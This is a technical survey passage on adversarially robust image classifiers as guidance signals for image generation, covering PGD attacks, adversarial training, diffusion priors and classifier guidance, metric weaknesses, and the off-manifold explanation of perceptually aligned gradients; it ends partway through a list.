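# Adversarially Robust Scorers as Guidance Signals: Perceptually Aligned Gradients and Generative Priors

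## Scorers, adversarial examples and generative priors

An adversarially robust scorer is a learned model whose rating of an input barely changes when someone alters the input slightly, even if they choose the alteration to change the rating as much as possible. The scorer may be an image classifier, which gives the probability that a picture shows, say, a goldfish, or a reward model, which rates how well a picture or text meets some standard. Researchers first wanted robust scorers for security, in systems such as self-driving cars and face recognition. They later found that these scorers can also guide image generation, because a scorer's gradient gives the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the rating.

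Steering image generation with an ordinary scorer tends to fail because the score rises to near certainty while the image remains noise. One remedy is to train the scorer to be robust. Another is to add a generative prior, a separate model of realistic images that keeps the search near them. It is much less clear whether a robust scorer can replace the prior or whether the two work best together.

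### Gradients on weights and gradients on pixels

A neural network classifier is a function of its weights and its input. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The same calculus works with the roles exchanged. Hold the weights fixed, compute how log p(y|x), the log-probability of a chosen class y for the image x, changes with each pixel, and move the pixels a small step that way:

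x ← x + η ∇ₓ log p(y|x)

Here η is the step size and ∇ₓ log p(y|x) is the input gradient. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that the same property makes a network easy to train and its inputs easy to tamper with.

Training is more constrained than gradient ascent on the input. In training, one set of weights has to suit perhaps a million images at once. Gradient ascent on a color image of 224 by 224 pixels can adjust 150,528 numbers, and its only objective is to raise one probability. A great many images achieve this without looking like anything recognizable.

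Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this procedure on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the target class 99.99% confidence. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. They also tried an evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps those with the highest confidence. It also produced unrecognizable images with confidence above 99%, without using a gradient, so the fault lies in the scorer rather than the search method.

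Nguyen and colleagues retrained their classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class, which only partly helped. They repeated this for fifteen networks with a classifier of handwritten digits, and evolution still produced new fooling images that were classified with 99.99% confidence. With the ImageNet classifier, the median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures into the fooling class, because people had evolved them with the same image encoding and the network had learned to detect that encoding.

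Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns p(y|x), how likely each class is given an image, but not p(x), how likely the image is to occur at all. The classifier therefore divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "goldfish" is far larger than the data manifold, the thin region where photographs of goldfish lie.

*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives an example in which even a perfect classifier has this problem. The data are single numbers from two equally common classes, which are normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 2. The best possible classifier gives the right-hand class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps rising as x grows. The probability is 73% at x = 1, the center of the class, and 99.995% at x = 10, although values near 10 are about 600 million times rarer in that class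 than values near 1. Gradient ascent on this probability therefore keeps increasing x and moves far away from the data.

Real classifiers add further errors. The usual training loss depends on the probabilities that a network assigns to labels for the training images, but it does not directly constrain how those probabilities change with the pixel values. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee that the input gradient is close to the true one.

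### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model's output changes greatly while people see no relevant difference. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change that an attack or a training method allows, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet pictures as about 130, and describes robust classifiers trained at radii of 1, 3 and 10.

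The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and defense. In the ℓ∞ version it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, using the correct label.
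3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a value has moved further than ε from the original, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

For small color photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8. The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient itself and scales the total change back to length ε whenever it exceeds that length. An attacker can also target a particular wrong class by raising that class's probability. This targeted attack is the gradient ascent described earlier with a limit on the total change, so the same few lines of code can fool one classifier and, with a larger radius, generate images with another.

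Adversarial training uses the attack to improve the model. Write θ for the weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over labeled training images. The inner maximum finds the worst change within the radius, and the outer minimum finds the weights for which even that worst change does little harm. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The method needs a strong inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained against a single large gradient step instead, the network overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

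Adversarial training made classifiers much more robust. An ordinary digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy dropped to 6.4% after one gradient step at radius 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, while the adversarially trained one kept 89.3% against the strongest PGD attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, robust training reached 45.8% accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3% for the same network design. Robustness also required larger networks, since small ones trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

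Adding random noise to the training images is a much weaker defense than adversarial training. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost never close to the worst one, so a classifier can tolerate heavy random noise and still be fooled by a tiny, deliberately chosen change. Noise-trained scorers are therefore different from adversarially robust ones, although papers sometimes call both "robust". Adversarial training also has the side effect of producing perceptually aligned gradients, which are input gradients that show features people associate with the target class.

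### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise. During training one takes a clean image x₀, draws random Gaussian noise z, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · z

As the time step t increases, αₜ falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). A network is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the noise z from the mixture xₜ and t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it predicts, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this until an image remains. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used 250 such steps for their ImageNet images in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*.

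This procedure acts as a prior because predicting noise estimates the log-density gradient, the direction in which an input becomes more probable under the data distribution. For a known clean image x₀, xₜ follows a Gaussian centered at √αₜ · x₀, and the gradient of its log-density is −z/√(1 − αₜ). The network is not given x₀, so training on squared error makes it output the average of z over all the clean images that could have produced xₜ. Fu and Wang (2026), in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, prove that this average yields the gradient of log p(xₜ), so removing the predicted noise moves xₜ toward more probable images at every noise level.

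### The identity behind guidance

To generate an image of a given class one wants the gradient of log p(x|y), the log-density of images within class y. Bayes' rule says

p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y)

Take logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to x. The term log p(y) does not contain x, so its gradient is zero, as *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) spells out for audio. What remains is

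∇ₓ log p(x|y) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + ∇ₓ log p(y|x)

The diffusion model, as the prior, supplies the gradient of log p(x), and the scorer supplies the gradient of log p(y|x). *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022), an overview, calls the scorer's gradient the "adversarial gradient", an apt label because an attacker who targets class y computes the same quantity.

In the example with two bell curves, the scorer's part is about +0.27 at x = 1 and the prior's part is about −0.27, so they cancel and the search stops at the center of the class. At x = 10 the scorer's part is nearly zero but still points outward, while the prior's part is about −4.5 and pulls the point back. Without the prior's part, guidance is plain gradient ascent on the input, and the point drifts to infinity.

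Classifier guidance applies the identity at each denoising step. The sampler computes the diffusion model's next step and shifts the result along the classifier's input gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale s. At s = 0 the classifier has no influence, and at s = 1 the sum matches the identity. Above 1, the sampler favors images that the classifier scores as especially typical of the class, which reduces variety. The classifier must be trained on noised images because it is applied to partly denoised ones. Song and colleagues trained such a classifier in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) by noising labeled photographs to random levels, and Dhariwal and Nichol did the same for ImageNet. Neither classifier was adversarially robust.

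The identity is exact for the true probabilities, but a trained classifier only estimates p(y|x), and any error in its gradient enters the sum multiplied by s.

### Measuring the results

Researchers judge generated images with several automatic measures. The Inception Score uses Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and rises from 1 toward 1,000 as the classifier's predictions become more confident for single images and more varied across images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of Inception's internal features for generated and real images, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie near those of real images, and recall is the share of real images whose features lie near those of generated ones. In Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments with a class-conditional ImageNet model, guidance at scale 10 raised precision from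 0.69 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.63 to 0.32.

The Inception Score and FID both rely on an ordinary classifier, so the method that fools classifiers can fool these measures too. Barratt and Sharma took images of random pixels, applied 100 small gradient steps toward one class after another, and reached an Inception Score of 986. FID is harder to distort by accident, but it has the same weakness. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimized noise to match the mean and covariance of the reference set's Inception features. The resulting static got an FID of 24.7, against 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference set, though both sets had only 512 images, which inflates FID. *AdvFD* (2026) reports a less contrived case, in which visible noise on generated images lowered their FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

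Guidance can inflate a metric without targeting it directly. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), pointed out that classifier guidance resembles a gradient-based attack on a classifier, and asked whether it improves FID and the Inception Score for that reason alone. The same concern applies to robust scorers. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, described their generated images as "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to transfer between models and so to receive confident predictions from Inception. Precision and recall usually use features from the same network, so they are only a partial check. Comparisons by human raters avoid the problem and deserve more weight where they exist.

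### Substitute and complement

A robust scorer is a substitute for a generative prior if it gives good outputs without one. One can test this by dropping the prior's part of the identity, following the scorer's gradient alone, and examining the outputs. "Good" can mean that people recognize the target class or, by a much stricter standard, that the images are comparable in quality to those from a system with a prior.

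A robust scorer complements a prior if it improves outputs when the prior is already present. A fair test keeps the prior fixed, replaces an ordinary or noise-trained scorer with a robust one, and tunes the guidance scale for each. Beating the unguided prior is not enough, because an ordinary scorer can do that too. A scorer could pass both tests or neither.

The bell-curve example suggests that the substitute claim is the harder one to support. The scorer in that example was perfect, yet following it led the search away from the data, because p(y|x) carries too little information about p(x). If robust classifiers can produce realistic images on their own, adversarial training must add something to their gradients that accurate classification does not require.

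## Images made with one robust classifier and no generative model

The first evidence that adversarial training adds something of this kind came from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), in which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues tried to explain why robust classifiers make more mistakes on clean images. They also compared the input gradients of robust and ordinary networks and found an obvious visual difference. A year later, largely the same group used it to generate images.

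### Attacks that produce the wrong class

Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed it as a picture, after only clipping and rescaling the values. The picture looked like static for ordinary classifiers but followed the edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones. This difference appeared on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

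A single gradient shows only the first step of an attack, so the group also ran PGD with far larger radii than it had used in training. The ℓ2 radius was 40 instead of 1 on Restricted ImageNet and 4.7 instead of 0.314 on CIFAR-10. The attack had no target class and only raised the loss for the correct label. It produced a noisy copy of the original photograph when run against an ordinary classifier, but against a robust one it produced features of another class, and the result could often pass for a picture of that class. Blends of the original and this image also looked plausible, which had until then mostly required generative models or hand-designed methods.

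These results rest on example pictures that readers judge by eye. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a direct test on people, in which small image changes computed from adversarially trained networks could make them see a different category of object, with a disruption effect of about 90% in one condition. Changes computed from ordinary networks did not have this effect. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the observation as a reason to train a guiding classifier adversarially.

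### Synthesis with a single ResNet-50

Two changes turned the attack into an image generator. Santurkar and colleagues aimed it at a chosen class instead of away from the correct one, and they started from a random seed instead of a photograph. Their only network was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. For ImageNet the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the classifier adversarially, with an ℓ2 radius of 3 and seven attack steps per image.
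2. Choose a class y, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the pixel values over the training images of that class.
3. Draw a seed x₀ from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
4. Take 60 gradient steps of size 1 that lower the loss for class y. Whenever the image moves further than 40 from the seed, project it back to that distance.

In symbols, the output is

x = argmin over ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x′, y), with x₀ ~ N(μ, Σ)

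The loss L is −log p(y|x′), so this is a targeted PGD attack with a large radius. The ascent always turns the same seed into the same image, so variety comes from the seeds. A full covariance matrix for 224×224 images would have more than 22 billion entries, so the group shrank the training images by a factor of 4 before fitting the Gaussian and enlarged the seeds afterward. A Gaussian captures only the average colors and how pairs of pixels vary together. A seed is therefore a blur with roughly the right colors in roughly the right places, and the classifier's gradient has to add the object.

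The same objective, with small additions, handles several other tasks. Inpainting fills a damaged region of a photograph x. Let m be a mask that equals 1 in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. The method minimizes

L(x′, y) + λ ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

The first term makes the picture as a whole look more like class y, and the second penalizes changes outside the damaged region. The user needs the correct label, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture. Santurkar and colleagues blanked out square patches and obtained fills that mostly resembled the originals. Some failures were still plausible pictures, and others were plainly wrong.

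Image translation turns a picture of a horse, for example, into a picture of a zebra. The group trained a robust classifier only to tell photographs of horses from photographs of zebras, then altered a horse picture to raise its zebra score. The training photographs did not have to come in matching pairs. The method also worked between apples and oranges and between summer and winter landscapes.

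Super-resolution starts from an enlarged small picture and searches among images close to it. Compared with the true high-resolution image, the robust classifier's result had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, of 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard enlargement formula. The gain is slight, but the robust classifier's pictures looked much sharper where they showed the object.

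In all these variants, most of the realism comes from a real photograph, so generating an image from a seed is the better test of whether a robust classifier can replace a generative prior.

### A high Inception Score and a poor FID

Santurkar and colleagues compared their samples with those of BigGAN, then a leading generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

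| Data set and measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception Score (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| ImageNet, FID (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Inception Score (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9.22 | 11.2 |

The ImageNet scores are only loosely comparable because the robust classifier's samples were 224 pixels on a side and BigGAN's were 256. At 128 pixels, BigGAN's Inception Score was only 166.5. But resolution is unlikely to explain why the classifier's FID was almost five times BigGAN's.

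The group attributed its high Inception Score to adversarial examples transferring to the Inception network, and BigGAN's better FID to GAN training, which directly rewards images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones.

The CIFAR-10 result fits the first explanation. On ImageNet the robust classifier uses the same classes as Inception, so raising its confidence should also raise Inception's. On CIFAR-10 its ten classes differ from Inception's, and the method scored below even WGAN-GP, an older GAN with an Inception Score of 8.4.

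The robust classifier meets the looser standard of the substitute test, since people can recognize the class in images made without a generative network, but it fails the stricter one. It beat BigGAN on only one measure, which is also the measure its method is most likely to inflate.

The robust classifier used to make the ImageNet samples labeled only 45% of pictures correctly. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) reports 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The robust classifier's gradient was still far more useful.

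A simple model in the paper by Tsipras and colleagues suggests why. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. An ordinary classifier adds up the weak features and is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker can reduce its accuracy to below 1% by shifting every weak feature slightly toward the wrong label. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%. If photographs resemble this model, ignoring faint patterns makes a robust classifier less accurate, but it also means that following its gradient amplifies few of them.

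### Where the information about realistic images came from

Santurkar and colleagues used neither a trained generator nor the smoothness penalties that earlier researchers had needed to get recognizable images from ordinary classifiers. Information about realistic images still entered their procedure in several places.

The most obvious is the seed. A Gaussian fitted to the photographs of a class is itself a generative model, though a crude one. If the class has n training images x₁, …, xₙ, a draw from the fitted Gaussian has the same distribution as

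x₀ = μ + (1/√n) · Σᵢ zᵢ (xᵢ − μ)

where the zᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. Every seed is thus the class's average picture plus a random blend of real photographs of that class. The group wanted seeds that resemble the data statistically, and expected a richer distribution, such as several Gaussians per class, to give better samples.

Later experiments show how much the starting image matters. Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, took images from many different generators and refined them all with one robust ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 they used a classifier adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the same radius as in the synthesis experiments. The results depended heavily on the generator:

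| Source of the starting images | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, an early kind of generator | 152.0 | 88.7 |
| Simple class-conditional GAN | 29.3 | 8.9 |
| Improved version of BigGAN | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The classifier improved all three sets of images, but the autoencoder's remained much worse than the others, even though Ganz and Elad let the classifier change them 25 times as much as the BigGAN images. If the robust classifier contained a full model of realistic images, the starting images would matter much less.

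The radius also adds information, because it keeps the result near the seed. A limit of 40 is less than a third of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, so it preserves much of the seed's color and layout. On CIFAR-10, the limit of 30 probably had no effect. The search took 60 steps of size 0.5. If 0.5 is the length of each step, as is usual for ℓ2 attacks, 60 steps could not have moved the image further than 30 even without the limit.

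Ganz and Elad varied the radius while refining ImageNet pictures from a diffusion model. A range of moderate radii improved both the Inception Score and FID. Too large a radius still improved the Inception Score but worsened FID, because the images became less diverse. Santurkar and colleagues used a large radius and also got a high Inception Score and a poor FID.

The last source is training. The classifier learned from real photographs, and the people who designed the training chose to make it resist perturbations too small to matter to a human viewer. Tsipras and colleagues write that this choice "encodes some prior for human perception", and Engstrom and colleagues call robustness a "human prior" on the features that a network learns. This prior teaches the classifier which changes to ignore, but unlike a diffusion model, it does not estimate how probable an image is or pull a search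 back once it has left the data manifold. A later explanation, off-manifold robustness, is more specific about which changes the classifier needs to ignore.

### Ascent without a limit

If the noise was absent mainly because of the seed and the radius, removing them should bring it back. An unlimited search with an ordinary scorer has little chance of ending at a photograph. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) used gradient ascent on CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture fits a caption, and found images with ratings of at least 0.6, about twice what natural pictures typically get for a simple caption. The set of such images has roughly 100 times as many dimensions as the set of natural images.

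Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to move Restricted ImageNet photographs toward other classes, taking 500 steps and staying within a distance of 300 from each original. The maximum distance between two images of this size is about 388 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the limit excluded little. The results still resembled the target classes. The group reported no scores for these images, so it is unclear how much quality or variety they lost.

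Engstrom and colleagues removed the limit by setting the radius to 1,000. They worked with the network's representation, the activations in the layer just before the class scores, rather than the scores. In one experiment they took 200 steps to raise a single activation, starting from photographs or random noise. With a robust network, raising a given activation produced the same recognizable feature, such as stripes or red limbs, from every starting point. With an ordinary network, the result was an abstract pattern or a picture much like the starting image.

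In a second experiment, they adjusted an image over 10,000 steps to make its representation match that of a target photograph. The robust network's results looked like the target even when the search began from noise or the target's class was absent from training. An ordinary network's results often looked more like the starting image. Because the target is a real photograph, this experiment shows how much visual information the representation retains, not whether the network can generate a realistic picture on its own. The first experiment uses no target photograph, but it produces features rather than complete scenes.

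These experiments show that a long ascent on a robust network does not end in static, so recognizable content requires neither the Gaussian seed nor a small radius. This answers part of the objection, but the images may still look unrealistic. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, generated images by raising class confidence within a fixed radius. On CIFAR-10, pointed ears appeared on cats, wheels on cars and antlers on deer. On Restricted ImageNet, the right features also appeared, but viewers could often tell that the images were synthetic because the parts did not line up.

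Augustin and colleagues also found that robust classifiers remain overconfident about images that belong to none of their classes. They showed CIFAR-10 classifiers pictures from other data sets and recorded the highest class probability for each. An ideal classifier with ten classes would give about 10%. The ordinary classifier averaged 62.0% and an adversarially trained one 55.8%. The average fell to 33.9% when they also trained the classifier to give every class equal probability on perturbed pictures from outside the ten classes. So adversarial training on the labeled classes alone leaves much of the problem from the bell-curve example, that a high p(y|x) does not imply a realistic x. Training a classifier to also model the data is a more thorough remedy.

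Researchers who wanted detailed images from random noise have added priors back. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) built an image editor that starts from random noise and follows a classifier's gradient. They penalized abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, matched feature statistics to those of a source photograph, and trained a discriminator to compare small patches with that photograph. They also trained the classifier at an ℓ2 radius of only 0.05, because strongly robust classifiers were less accurate and tended to lose fine edges and details. This is only indirect evidence against using a robust classifier alone, since a classifier this weakly robust may need more help than the one Santurkar and colleagues used.

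### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training is not the only way to make a classifier robust. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the synthesis experiments with randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier f by its average over many noised copies of the input:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + z)], with z ~ N(0, σ²I)

The smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input. The proof applies to this averaged classifier, not to the underlying network f, which in the main experiments was trained only with noise added to its inputs.

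Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added noise of σ = 0.5. This noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194, nearly five times their search radius of 40. The smoothed classifier's average over noise can't be computed exactly, so at each step they averaged the gradients at 20 noisy copies of the current image. When the search started from photographs, the smoothed classifier produced visible features of the target class, much as an adversarially trained one does, while an ordinary classifier produced grain.

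They also generated images from Gaussian seeds. The results looked like the target class but often lacked overall coherence. The picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.25, the search tended to scatter features of the class across the picture, while with σ = 1 it tended to draw a single object. More noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate, so here too the less accurate scorer gave the better gradient.

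Adversarial training and randomized smoothing both produce robust classifiers with perceptually aligned gradients, though the two methods otherwise have little in common. This supports the conjecture by Kaur and colleagues that such gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. However, their evidence consists of example images, and they did not establish the cause.

### A robust classifier that had learned too little

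A robust classifier can still learn the wrong features. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse-and-zebra classifier with perturbations limited in the ℓ∞ norm instead of the ℓ2 norm, they could not use it to turn zebras into horses, apparently because it associated horses with blue sky. Blue sky is a large, visible feature that no small perturbation can add or remove, so a classifier can rely on it and still be robust.

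The group attributed the failure to the task being too easy, since a classifier with only two classes may be able to tell them apart by background alone. They recommended richer data sets, where such shortcuts work less well, and noted that generative methods for image translation also sometimes change the background instead of the animal. Adversarial training can stop a scorer from giving high scores to invisible noise, but the scorer can still rely on a visible shortcut that fits the training labels.

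## Why robust training gives recognizable gradients

The horse-and-zebra classifier was insensitive to invisible noise but still relied on a visible shortcut. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation for both facts in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They argue that robust training mainly removes a classifier's sensitivity to changes that lead off the data manifold. The remaining gradient points along the manifold, so a small step in its direction turns one realistic image into another. Under this explanation, a classifier can still rely on any visible feature that helps predict the label.

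### Sensitivity off the data manifold

An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space. Suppose realistic images lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, that has only k dimensions. Near an image x the surface is almost flat, and the directions along it form the tangent space at x. Any change u to the image is the sum of an on-manifold part Pu, which lies in the tangent space, and an off-manifold part P⊥u, which is perpendicular to it. Turning a dog's head slightly is an on-manifold change, while adding static is almost entirely off-manifold.

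Srinivas and colleagues call a scorer f ρ₁-off-manifold robust if random off-manifold noise changes its output little compared with unrestricted noise:

E[(f(x + P⊥u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

Its gradients have ρ₂-on-manifold alignment if only a small share of the gradient's squared length lies outside the tangent space:

‖P⊥∇ₓf(x)‖² / ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

A gradient in a random direction would have an average off-manifold share of (d − k)/d. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, the number of pixel values, and the group took k to be 128, so the share would be 96%.

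The group proved that the two properties are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, for normally distributed noise as its size goes to zero. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the dot product of the gradient and u. If the components of u are independent with variance σ², the square of this product averages σ²‖∇ₓf(x)‖². When the noise is off-manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, so the average is σ²‖P⊥∇ₓf(x)‖². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared norm.

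For larger noise, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves, because a long step perpendicular to the manifold could land on another part of it.

The theorem holds for any smooth scorer and any choice of subspace, so it can't show that robust training has this effect. It turns a question about how gradients look into a question about sensitivity, which is easier to measure and reason about.

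### Why a uniform penalty acts mainly off the manifold

Robust training does not single out off-manifold directions, so it is not obvious why off-manifold sensitivity should disappear first.

Part of the answer is that ordinary training leaves a lot of it in place. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a two-layer network whose training data lie in a flat subspace. Each update changes a neuron's incoming weights by a combination of training inputs, and these inputs have no component outside the subspace. The weights in the outside directions therefore keep their random starting values throughout training. If ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace and a share a of the neurons is active, the off-subspace part of the gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

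√(aℓ / 2d)

when ℓ is large. With half the neurons active and 96% of the dimensions outside, this is about 0.49, however long the training lasts. Under further conditions, Melamed and colleagues prove that a small step outside the subspace flips the predicted label. Starting from smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust to such steps.

A flat subspace is a reasonable approximation for real photographs, although they do not actually lie in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

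Robust training then reduces this leftover sensitivity because doing so costs no accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues make the argument for a penalty on the length of the input gradient. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the training objective splits into

E[ L(f(x), y) + λ‖P∇ₓf(x)‖² + λ‖P⊥∇ₓf(x)‖² ]

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The training images lie on the manifold. To classify them, the output has to change along the manifold, for example between a cat and a dog, so the on-manifold penalty conflicts with the classification loss. The off-manifold penalty has no such conflict, and training can push it toward zero. For a linear scorer with a penalty on its weights, the result is exact: training removes all weight outside the span of the data. For a deep network, the argument assumes that training can adjust the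 two parts of the gradient independently.

When the radius ε is small, adversarial training is roughly the same as training on clean images with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. This is because the most damaging change of ℓ2 length ε follows that gradient and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's length.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested how much of adversarial training's effect such a penalty can reproduce on ImageNet. A Swin Transformer image classifier trained with the gradient penalty reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4. Adversarial training reached 56.1%, and ordinary training zero. The gradients of both robust networks followed the edges of objects and looked much alike.

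The penalty worked only in networks with smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLU activations, which have a sharp corner at zero, reached 6.8% accuracy under attack, while one with a smooth alternative reached 30.0%. Adversarial training gave between 31% and 34% with either kind, so it is more dependable than the penalty, even if much of its effect comes from the same mechanism.

### The signal manifold

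A gradient can lie along the data manifold and still change parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the class. Srinivas and colleagues expect a good classifier to avoid this as well. They consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal one that knows the true distribution of images in every class. If all classes are equally common, its gradient is

∇ₓ log p(y|x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ₓ log p(x|j)

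where the sum runs over all classes j. Every gradient on the right lies along the data manifold, so their combination does too. (Strictly, these densities are zero off the manifold, so the group assumes a slightly noised version of the data that has a density everywhere.)

Suppose the background has the same distribution in every class. It then contributes the same vector to each class's log-density gradient. Because the probabilities p(j|x) sum to 1, the sum subtracts that vector exactly once, which cancels the background's contribution. The ideal gradient therefore changes only the parts of the picture that carry information about the class. The group calls these parts the signal and the rest the distractor. The signal manifold is the data manifold with the distractor masked out. They hypothesize that people find a gradient meaningful if and only if it lies along the signal manifold.

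If the background is a distractor, even an ideal classifier gives no direction for improving it, so a realistic background has to come from the seed or from a generative model.

The training data determine what counts as signal. A shortcut that predicts the label, such as blue sky for horses, is signal even though a person would call it background. In a data set with many varied classes, almost every background may be somewhat informative. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the division can then fail because the whole image counts as signal. Their definition also assigns each pixel entirely to one side or the other, so it cannot separate an object's shape from its lighting.

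### What the experiments measured

The group trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robustness objectives and varied the strength of each. One objective penalized the length of the input gradient, and another penalized changes in the output under random noise. They also trained some classifiers adversarially with ℓ2 perturbations and others with noise, which the paper describes as randomized smoothing.

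They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them. Changing each number slightly moves the reconstruction in one direction, and the 128 directions together approximate the tangent space. They then projected random noise either onto these directions or away from them, and measured how much a perturbation of fixed size changed the classifier's output.

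With little or no robust training, off-manifold noise moved the output more than on-manifold noise. As the group strengthened the robustness objective, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, as expected from the penalty argument. On-manifold sensitivity fell only under still stronger training, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was similar across the training methods, including noise training. The noise-trained classifiers in standard classifier guidance may therefore already have some of this benefit, depending on how much noise was used in their training.

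To measure perceptual alignment, the group compared each classifier's input gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the log-density gradient, treating both as images. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an image classifier and agrees well with human judgments. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, similarity rose with robustness, peaked and then declined. On full-size ImageNet, where the group used classifiers that others had already trained, similarity only rose.

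From these curves they distinguish three regimes:

- Weakly robust classifiers are accurate but remain sensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients look like noise.
- Bayes-aligned classifiers are still accurate but respond less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Their gradients are recognizable.
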